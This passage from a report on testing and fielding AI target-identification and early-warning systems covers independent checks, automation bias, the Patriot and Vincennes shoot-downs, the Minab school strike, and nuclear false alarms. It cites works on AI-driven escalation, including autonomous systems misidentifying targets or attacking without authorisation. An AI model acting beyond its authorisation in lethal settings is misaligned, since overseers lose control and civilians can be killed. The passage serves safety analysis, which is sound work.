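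Suppose 5% of the claims that reach this stage are wrong. If the second analyst works independently and misses one in ten of those, 0.5% of all claims will be errors that get through. If the second analyst has already read the output and accepts half of the wrong claims, the figure rises to 2.5%. A second analyst who puts the same question to the same chatbot adds almost no check. Even a careful analyst cannot correct for a forged manifest if both analysts rely on it, so the check works best when the second analyst can also consult a different kind of evidence, such as a photograph of the cargo being loaded.

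Checking every sentence this way would take too long during an operation, so the analyst can start with the statements that would change the decision if they were false. The decision to board the Chinese ship depended on its cargo, so the claim about the cargo needed checking against the manifest and the intercepts before the rest of the report.

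## Fielding the system with human review and independent checks

A second sensor, a second network or a human reviewer makes a target-identification system safer only if it can be right when the first answer is wrong. The original intercepts, for example, are a useful check on a chatbot's claim about a cargo because they can be right when the chatbot is wrong. A check helps less the more often it makes the same mistakes as the system it is checking.

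### What a second check adds

In the earlier launcher search, a sensor that caught 95% of launchers with a 1% false-alarm rate produced 10,094 alarms from a million vehicles. Only 95 of them, or 0.94%, were real. Suppose a second sensor with the same error rates checks each of those vehicles, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's. It would flag about 90 of the 95 launchers (95%) and about 100 of the 9,999 harmless vehicles (1%). A vehicle flagged by both sensors would therefore be a launcher about 47% of the time. The second alarm multiplies the odds that a vehicle is a launcher by 95, from about 1:105 to about 0.9:1.

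A third independent sensor would leave 86 launchers and one harmless vehicle. But each sensor also misses some launchers. Of the original 100, 95 would pass the first sensor, 90 the first two and 86 all three.

If the second sensor makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it confirms all 10,094 alarms and the probability stays at 0.94%. Most real pairs of sensors probably fall in between.

| Share of the first sensor's false alarms that the second repeats | False alarms left | Chance that a confirmed alarm is real |
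|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 100 | 47% |
| 2% | 200 | 31% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| 100% (identical errors) | 9,999 | 0.94% |

In every row, the second sensor, tested on its own, catches 95% of launchers and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. Testing the two sensors separately therefore cannot show whether the second check is very useful or worthless.

Testers can measure how often the second sensor repeats the first sensor's mistakes by showing it the objects that fooled the first. If the first sensor mistook 300 different vehicles for launchers and the second rejects them all, testers can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the second repeats no more than 1% of such mistakes. If the first sensor's false-alarm rate is 1%, testers would have to show it about 30,000 harmless vehicles to find those 300.

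### Where shared errors come from

Two networks tend to share errors if they were trained on the same images. If every launcher in those images stood on concrete, both networks may mistake a lorry on concrete for a launcher, even if different companies built the networks. An attack designed against one network may also fool the other.

RAND recommended combining different kinds of sensor because they usually share fewer errors than sensors of the same kind. But thick fog degrades both cameras and infrared sensors, and an opponent who knows that a system uses both can build a decoy with a heater inside to fool them.

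It is easy to overlook that several checks depend on the same database. Suppose a planner looks up a building, a lawyer reviews the planner's file, and software compares the coordinates with a list of approved targets. If all three rely on one record of what the building is for, none of them will catch an error in that record. Testers should trace each check back to the data it uses and count those that rely on the same record as a single check.

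A person looking at a photograph may notice things a network misses, so human review could be a fairly independent check. The review becomes less independent if the reviewer sees the network's label first.

### Experiments on automation bias

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator, some with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told them that the gauges were always right but the aid could be wrong. When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without the aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

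Experience helps only partly. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms, each shown with a grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of these suggested grades wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
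| Long | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If reviewers of the launcher alarms did as well as the most experienced group, they would keep 78 of the 95 real alarms and about 5,450 of the 9,999 false ones. The chance that an alarm is real would rise from 0.94% before review to 1.4% among the alarms they kept. This is only a rough illustration, because that group had five members and grading a mammogram is not the same task as accepting or rejecting an alarm.

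Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) studied a task closer to military targeting. In a simulated command exercise, 18 people chose which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. One version of the software organised the relevant information, while three others recommended a choice. When the software was right 80% of the time, its errors harmed people's decisions more if it made recommendations. At 60% reliability, errors harmed decisions with both kinds of software. The researchers advised that designers who cannot guarantee reliable recommendations should let users inspect the underlying data instead.

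In the largest experiment on military identification, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, so trained analysts may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that a one-day introduction to AI will make operators better judges of it.

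Reviewers can also reject too many alarms. If 99% of alarms are false, someone who rejects every alarm without looking is right 99% of the time and misses every launcher. Overall accuracy is therefore an almost useless measure of a reviewer's work.

Airport security software inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images to check whether screeners notice them. A targeting team could test its reviewers in a similar way by adding images of known lorries falsely labelled "launcher" to their queue, along with images of real launchers, as long as nobody can mistake the test items for live targets. If the reviewers reject all 60 false labels in a test, they probably accept no more than 5% of such labels. The team can also have reviewers record their own label before the software shows its answer. This takes longer, so it may be practical only for alarms that could lead to an attack.

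### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Air-defence crews had trouble checking a machine's output long before neural networks were common. Patriot, a US missile system, used rules written by engineers to classify radar tracks by features such as speed and course. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

On 23 March, a US battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew believed they were under attack. The British board of inquiry found that the classification rules were broader than they needed to be to cover the missiles Iraq might have had. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and their training had not prepared them to recognise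 false alarms.

The second check was identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado didn't reply, and the board thought a power failure was the most likely reason. The battery also lacked the codes for another IFF mode. Its communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew could not easily get a wider picture of the air traffic from other units.

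Silence is much weaker evidence than a reply. A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles in the war and about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties, or more than 4,500 sorties for each missile. Suppose missiles never reply and one friendly aircraft in 20 fails to. Silence then raises the chance that a track is a missile from about 1 in 4,600 to about 1 in 230. The radar classification would have to be strong evidence by itself to make it likely that the track is a missile.

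On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), commanders had responded to the first accident by keeping launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire without a further order. When what looked like a ballistic missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired. Scharre suggests that interference between nearby Patriot radars may have caused the false track. If he is right, having several radars of the same kind contributed to the error, even though the extra radars might have been expected to reveal it.

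The Defense Science Board found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach would have made more sense under a heavy missile attack, when there is little time and many tracks are hostile, than with many friendly aircraft in the sky.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible and that outdated target data might explain the strike. In July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released the Pentagon's findings. The findings were still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes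 Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

Counts of the dead differ. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian harm, identified 157 people by name, including 123 children. A UN fact-finding mission gave the same two figures. In April, a local prosecutor announced 156 deaths, down from an earlier official count of 168. Some press accounts, including Klare's, report more than 170.

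The outdated record is the best-supported part of the explanation. Brumfiel (2026) reported for NPR that satellite images show a wall went up between the school and the neighbouring military base sometime from 2013 to 2016. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation into why the people choosing targets did not learn of the changes. An intelligence analyst noticed them in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

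These reviews were not independent if they all began from the same record. A recent photograph, a map service or a list of local businesses could have contradicted that record. No public account of the strike describes a neural network mislabelling an image of the school.

Accounts of the software's role have changed. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officials and people familiar with the campaign, who attributed the error to the people who had compiled target lists over many years. EconoTimes relays a later Bloomberg report in which people involved in the internal review said that the Maven Smart System had recommended the site for attack and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Bloomberg still described people as making the decision. The two accounts are partly compatible, since Maven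 could have recommended the site because a human-made list described it as military.

Bloomberg also found that some staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), whose headline goes further than the findings it relays. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it. If both statements are accurate, each side may have believed the other was checking the record.

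Some critics blame the pace of strikes that AI allowed. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Former officials told O'Connor that the people behind the systems may have been unable to keep up. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

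Staffing is a better measure of how much review 1,000 targets in a day could get than the average of one every 86 seconds. Many people worked in parallel, and planners had chosen many targets long before, so the average isn't the time each target received. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, according to Erfan. If a proper check takes two hours, one person can check four targets in an eight-hour day and ten people can check 40, so even the original team would have needed 25 days for 1,000 targets. No civilian-harm specialist assessed the school.

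Haste is still the less certain explanation. The database entry was wrong for years before the war, when nobody was in a hurry. Central Command reviewed its targets before the attack, but according to The Decoder, it is unclear whether the command used an optional procedure for checking the underlying intelligence. Someone may have skipped a final check for lack of time, but only the unpublished findings are likely to show whether that happened.

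Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and analysts have more open-source information about civilian activity. The added information matters most, because software that re-examines a wrong record without other sources will probably miss the error. Maven still cannot correct the official database, so another system may later use the same wrong entry.

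Such flags can be useful even if most are false. Suppose ten of 1,000 target records are dangerously out of date, and the software flags nine of those and 5% of the sound ones. Analysts then have about 59 records to examine instead of 1,000. The software would still miss one bad record, so an unflagged record should not be treated as approved.

### The Barisha strike and civilian deaths in Somalia

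An accurate detection can also contribute to a disastrous decision. During the October 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack. *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), reports that the attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and has never released the results of a second review.

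If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and someone wrongly concluded that it was a threat. A second sensor confirming the vehicle would have added no evidence about who was inside. A commander needs to know which claim a second check supports before counting it as confirmation.

Shabibi also examined Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures for the two years before and after.

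| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths per strike rose from 0.39 to 0.52. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore correspond to the larger number of strikes, and 19 to the higher rate. A single very deadly strike could account for the 19.

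The share of strikes that harmed civilians is also uncertain. It rose from about nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) to about 31 of 153 (one in five). Even if the risk per strike had not changed, a gap at least that large would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time. The rise in the number of strikes is much too large to be explained by chance.

Maven may have contributed to that rise, since one of its purposes is to find more targets. But any of three other changes at about the same time could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without new software. President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities in 2017, which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. Lower-ranking officers could now approve strikes, and the military made more use of contractors.

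To separate the causes, researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven, so that they could compare them with other strikes under the same rules and in similar places. The Pentagon rarely discloses this. The title of The Intercept's version, Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), is accurate about the order of events, but the figures do not establish that the software caused the deaths. They also don't support the claim that AI made strikes safer for civilians. Shabibi found no evidence that it did, and testing that claim would require the same data.

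### Current US rules on testing and human judgement

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is the January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and a person does not have to approve every shot. The directive also requires realistic testing. Senior officials must review most new weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, once before development and again before fielding.

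Software that proposes targets for people to approve generally doesn't need that senior review, even if the people approve almost everything. The international talks on autonomous weapons have a similar gap. According to Bot Mutiny, the definition under discussion at the United Nations in November 2026 covers systems that both select and strike a target, which would leave out Maven. Testers of target-identification software therefore can't assume the weapons rules will require the checks they need. The Pentagon's 2024 testing manual, which calls for independent test data, is more relevant to their work.

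The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, issued by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, prioritizes speed. It calls for new commercial models to reach users within 30 days of their public release and creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law. It also tells the department to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". The strategy did not repeal Directive 3000.09, but a month is little time to test a new language model on military material. The Pentagon also has fewer people to do that testing, because in May 2025 Hegseth ordered its operational testing office to shrink to 46 staff, about half its previous size.

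Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said in May that troops "have to be very careful" about using AI in lethal operations, according to the Associated Press article *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). He could imagine AI determining what to hit if people were confident it would direct violence only where they intended.

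In 2026, after Minab, Central Command strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises an attack, The Yeshiva World reports. Other commands may have different procedures. Meanwhile, Maven is becoming a programme of record, with a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget, so its weaknesses may affect many more users.

### Monitoring, withdrawal and retesting

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, concluded that the service's existing test procedures do not translate directly to AI. It called for attention to testing throughout a system's life and to how errors spread between AI systems. A test before fielding covers one version of the software, one group of reviewers and one set of conditions, all of which change over time.

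Counting false alarms is the simplest form of monitoring. Suppose the requirement allows a false-alarm rate of at most 0.0095% and the system examines 100,000 harmless vehicles a day. A system that just meets the requirement would average 9.5 false alarms a day, and chance alone would produce 20 or more on about one day in 500. If the rate tripled, there would be 20 or more on over nine days in ten. Twenty false alarms in a day is therefore a reasonable trigger for an investigation, provided that a lorry parked in view all day counts only once.

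In wartime, a team may never find out whether some alarms were right. If it confirms that 20 of 100 alarms were real and 30 were false, and never resolves the other 50, the share that were real could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. The team should report all three counts. Leaving out the unresolved alarms gives 40%, which is correct only if the same share of them were real. Counting every destroyed object as a confirmed target would be worse, because the strike may have destroyed the evidence of what the object was.

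The team needs a separate check for missed targets. Analysts can search a random sample of images in which the system reported nothing, or the army can park some of its own vehicles in the search area without telling the operators. The team should also record changes that may come before errors, such as new sensor angles, a rising share of "unknown" answers or older target records. If reviewers begin to approve alarms in three seconds instead of 30, they have almost stopped checking them, even though the software's error rate may be unchanged.

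Commanders should decide in advance what will make them withdraw the system, because people who depend on it during an operation will find reasons to keep it. Suitable triggers include a false-alarm rate clearly above the limit, a strike on a protected site, a pattern that repeatedly fools the detector, and evidence of poisoned data. One named person needs the authority to act on these triggers. Commanders can also stop using the system to support strikes but keep using it to choose where to send a drone. Staff have to practise working without the system, or commanders won't realistically be able to switch it off.

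Every update needs a new test. Directive 3000.09 requires this for weapons, including when machine learning changes how a system operates, and software that only proposes targets needs it for the same reason. Suppose an old detector makes 200 errors on 10,000 test images and its replacement makes 180. The replacement might have corrected 110 of the old errors and introduced 90 new ones. The net gain of 20 is small enough to be due to chance, and if most of the 90 are buses mislabelled as launchers, the update has made the system more dangerous. Testers should run both versions on the same images and examine every image that the old version got right and the new one got wrong.

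They can keep a fixed set of images for this comparison, but they also need fresh images that the developers haven't tuned the network on. The test also has to cover the parts around the detector. Even if the detector's weights have not changed, a new language model needs its own test for invented statements, and a new screen layout needs a test with reviewers.

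## Handling an alarm during a military confrontation

A system that has passed every test will still raise false alarms. In a confrontation, the people who receive one may have only minutes to respond, and an opponent will be watching what they do.

### How a wrong label becomes a wrong act

Suppose two countries have moved forces to a disputed border. One country's detector labels a column of lorries carrying pipes as missile launchers leaving their base. Real launchers could fire within ten minutes, and most of the country's bombers are parked at two airfields. A commander who waits for a better image might lose the bombers, so she orders them into the air. The opponent's radars pick up dozens of bombers taking off. Its commanders don't know that the lorries prompted this, and they send their real launchers out of the base to protect them. The first country's next satellite pass shows launchers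 on the road, so the alarm looks correct.

Each of these decisions can be defended on its own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that other armed forces can interpret an error as a deliberate act, and that a conflict can escalate without an AI system deciding to start a war. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes a similar path to escalation in proxy wars, where autonomous systems could misidentify a target or attack a great power's forces without authorisation.

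The fear of losing forces by waiting matters because the more harm a missed attack would do, the lower the probability of an attack needed to justify acting. If the country's forces could survive an attack and strike back later, waiting might do only a hundredth as much harm as attacking by mistake, and acting would be justified only if the probability of a real attack were at least 99%.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI could lower this threshold by making an opponent's missiles and submarines easier to find. A state that fears losing its nuclear weapons has to take less clear signs of attack seriously. Software that recognises missile launchers well could therefore make war more likely, even if it never raised a false alarm.

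### How expectation changes what an alarm means

Suppose a warning system detects 95% of attacks and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. On a quiet day, when the chance of an attack is one in a million, an alarm raises that chance to only about 0.01%. In a crisis, when the chance might be one in 100, the same alarm raises it to 49%.

| Chance of an attack before the alarm | After an alarm, with a 1% false-alarm rate | After an alarm, with a 10% false-alarm rate |
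|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.94% | 0.09% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 51% |

The last column matters because a crisis can also change the false-alarm rate. Armies leave their usual bases, put up camouflage and set out decoys, so the system receives more inputs unlike those in its tests. If the rate rises to 10%, an alarm during the crisis has only a 9% chance of being real. An operator who doesn't know the rate has changed will still think the chance is 49%, and the screen shows nothing that would correct that estimate.

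Each side's response can also raise the other's estimate of the chance of an attack. Suppose a mass take-off of bombers is five times as likely before an attack as at other times. An opponent that had put the chance of an attack at 1% would raise it to 4.8% after seeing the take-off, and to 83% if its own detector also gave an alarm. But in the border example the bombers took off because of a false alarm, so the take-off was not evidence of a plan to attack.

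### The NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980

The best-documented false alarms come from early-warning systems for nuclear missiles. US satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars then track the missiles. In 1979 the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters in Colorado, analysed these data and sent the results to the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers.

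On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack entered NORAD's live warning display. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon also received data directly from the sensors, so they noticed inconsistencies within a minute. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the satellites and radars were working normally and detected none. A conference of senior officers judged the alarm false in under six minutes. According to the Archive, a president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

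The alarms of June 1980 came from a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD checked its communication lines by constantly sending a message in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs the night of 3 June from declassified records.

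| Washington time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 | Strategic Air Command's display shows two missiles from submarines, then 200 |
| 2:27 | Bomber crews go to their aircraft and start the engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:31 | The display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles from submarines |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon calls a first-level conference |
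| 2:40 | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 2:49 | The Pentagon moves to a second-level conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 2:58 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, found that all the command posts had recognised the data as false within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, and the numbers followed no sensible pattern and differed between posts. The senators accepted the explanation that the Pentagon called the second conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation far too generous, since NORAD had already rejected the alarm twice. He thinks the officers kept following their checklists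 after they had stopped believing the display.

Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the error came back. Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to the bombers and kept them on alert for 13 minutes after the Pentagon's conference had ended.

Sources disagree on the date of one well-known false alarm. Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was told in a 3 a.m. phone call that about 250 Soviet missiles were coming. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The Archive dates this to November 1979, but Podvig connects it with 3 June 1980. The hour and the numbers fit June better, though Gates was not there and heard the story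 from Brzezinski.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way come close to starting a nuclear war during these alarms. But in 1985 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, testified that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both statements may be fair, because there were many steps between starting a bomber's engines and sending it to attack.

From January 1979 to June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine conferences and 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four alarms reached the second level, and none reached the third, which would have brought in the president. Two of the four were the computer errors of November and June. In the other two, sensors had detected a falling rocket body and a Soviet training launch. Getting through all four without a disaster is weak evidence of safety, because there would be a 6% chance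 of doing so even if each alarm had a 50% chance of causing one. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same errors could have had worse results during a serious confrontation with Moscow.

### The Soviet satellite alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, software at the Soviet early-warning satellite centre reported a missile launch from the United States, then several more within minutes. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. The officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, and his crew checked the equipment and found no fault, but the satellite's visual picture did not confirm the launches. Petrov also thought that a surprise attack was unlikely and that a real one would involve far more missiles. He did not fully trust the satellite system, which had entered service only nine months earlier. An investigation later reportedly found that the software had misprocessed the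 satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) gives the usual version, in which Petrov decided not to report the warning to his superiors. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) gives a less dramatic account, in which the alarm apparently went to the General Staff automatically and Petrov then reported that it was false. Few documents are available, so this account rests mainly on interviews, memoirs and semi-official histories.

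Podvig considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated", mostly because of how Soviet leaders planned to retaliate. They expected to wait for confirmation that nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. On a warning alone, they would probably have issued at most a preliminary command, which made it technically possible to send a launch order. Soviet planners assumed in one document that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets. The leadership could therefore doubt an alarm and still be able to retaliate if it proved real.

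The US war plan included an option to launch missiles while under attack. In autumn 1979 William Odom, a White House military adviser, argued against relying on it (National Security Archive, 2019). He thought the warning systems were "just not good enough" and that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos.

Russia's doctrine now allows it to use nuclear weapons when it receives reliable data about an attack. The 2020 version covered ballistic missile launches, and the 2024 version added the mass take-off of other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that these statements are partly meant to make attackers less certain, and that the old procedures may not have changed much. But under the new wording, a mistake about aircraft could matter as well as one about missiles.

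### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighters also used. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), about seven minutes passed between the first radar contact and the decision to fire. The captain, Will Rogers, knew of a possible threat for about four minutes and had less than one minute to make the final decision.

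The crew labeled the airliner an F-14 after an operator once picked up a radio identification code that Iranian F-14s used. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, and he picked it up because his equipment was still set to the distance of the airport. In the last half minute before Rogers decided to fire, a crew member reported that the airliner was descending, although the ship's data showed it climbing through 12,000 feet. Medical experts suggested that under stress he had rejected information that did not fit the attack he expected. The officer advising Rogers had the altitude on a screen in front of him and did not check it.

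The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one around 4 July, and F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. Guidance for US forces in the Gulf also labelled every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy" before any sensor had measured anything. The head of Central Command later ordered the guidance corrected.

The Navy had several chances to catch the mistake. One officer on the Vincennes said the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgement. On a nearby frigate, USS Sides, the captain judged the aircraft harmless. Two of his crew remembered identifying it as a pilgrim flight and said they had told an officer, but the officer did not remember hearing this. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles and waited until the airliner was about 10 miles away, but nobody checked the altitude in the roughly minute and a half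 this gave him.

The airliner's silence also counted against it. The ship sent some warnings on a military frequency, addressed to an "Iranian fighter" or "Iranian F-14", and others on the international distress frequency, addressed to an unidentified aircraft at a stated course and speed. The pilots may not have realised that any were meant for their flight.

Senior officers disagreed about which errors mattered. The head of Central Command thought the report of falling altitude might have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 label, because the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile". If he was right, teaching a network to answer "unknown" will not protect civilians as long as a crew's procedures treat unknown aircraft as hostile.

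An earlier missed threat had also made false alarms more likely. In 1987 the frigate USS Stark failed to defend itself against an Iraqi aircraft, whose missiles killed 37 sailors. Revised rules of engagement then emphasised that captains did not have to wait to be shot at before defending their ships.

The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Iran accused the United States of shooting the airliner down deliberately. The first American account had said the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor. The newspaper's *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* explains that both claims were wrong. These errors probably made the American denial harder to believe.

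### What carries over to neural networks

None of these incidents involved a neural network, and on the Vincennes the automated system had the right altitude. The chairman recommended a display that would show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. A few lines of ordinary software could do this, so one lesson is to automate simple checks that people forget under stress.

In June 1980, the officers recognised the error partly because the numbers made no sense and differed from post to post. A model that combines many reports into one plausible picture could remove both clues, especially if every post gets its picture from the same model. Podvig adds that phoning NORAD might not help if the staff there did not know how an AI system had produced its assessment.

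The 1983 alarm is the closest parallel, because software gave a wrong answer in lighting it handled badly. Petrov's distrust of the new system helped him. Soviet crews were used to faults. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about 30 missile command centres an order to go on alert, and only one obeyed. If a neural network gave no false alarms for ten years, its operators would have good reason to trust it and might be less prepared for the first one.

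### Would AI make false alarms more or less dangerous?

Nobody has data from a real nuclear attack, so developers would have to train a warning network on simulations and missile tests. They could measure how often it raises false alarms on ordinary days, but not how often it would detect an actual attack. Several command posts using similar models could make the same mistake at once. An opponent, or a third party that wanted the two sides to fight, could try to provoke an alarm with decoys or false data. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race to develop AI would speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time to decide in a crisis.

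*Out of the Loop Again* sets out the opposite case, that AI might reduce both false alarms and misses because it can process large amounts of sensor data quickly. Fewer misses could also discourage a surprise attack by making it less likely to succeed. Investigators thought fatigue had contributed to the altitude error on the Vincennes, and software does not get tired. If software can compare readings from all the sensors in seconds, people have more of the remaining minutes to think.

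A simple model shows how both arguments can be partly right. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (2013), Barrett, Baum and Hostetler estimated the risk from the rate of false alarms, the chance of a crisis and the chance that leaders launch in response. In a much simplified version, the yearly risk is

serious false alarms per year × share that occur in a crisis × chance that leaders launch

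Four serious alarms in 18 months is about 2.7 a year. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of them occur in a crisis and leaders would launch in response to 1% of those. A mistaken launch would then happen about once in 3,750 years. If AI halved the number of false alarms but shorter deadlines tripled the chance that leaders would launch in response to one, the risk would rise by 50%. If AI removed 90% of false alarms, the risk would fall by 70% even with the tripled chance.

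The calculation uses a fixed value for the share of alarms that occur during a crisis, but decoys and unusual movements are most common in crises. A rise in that share from 1% to 10% would cancel the benefit of removing 90% of false alarms.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* treats escalation and de-escalation as separate rates. It judges that AI is somewhat likely to speed up escalation in the near term, and that false information produced by AI could make crises harder to calm. Better early warning and communication could offset or reverse the effect on de-escalation if governments introduce them in time. The paper also points out that peace does not prove the pressure to escalate was low, because de-escalation may have been strong enough to offset it. The same caution applies to the Cold War record.

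These recent works offer reasoned judgements about early warning, and there seems to be no public error rate for a neural network in that role. The argument that AI lowers risk is most convincing if AI adds a check and commanders keep the time it saves for making their decision. It is much weaker if they use the faster analysis to justify a shorter deadline.

### The cost of ignoring an alarm

People who receive too many false alarms may dismiss a real one. In the first half of 1980, US command posts held about 12 routine missile conferences a day. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack that followed false data. An opponent might create such confusion on purpose.

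Waiting for a second sensor to agree also means missing more real attacks. That may be acceptable when forces can survive an attack and respond later, but it is harder to accept for a ship's captain facing an incoming missile.

### Procedures for a crisis

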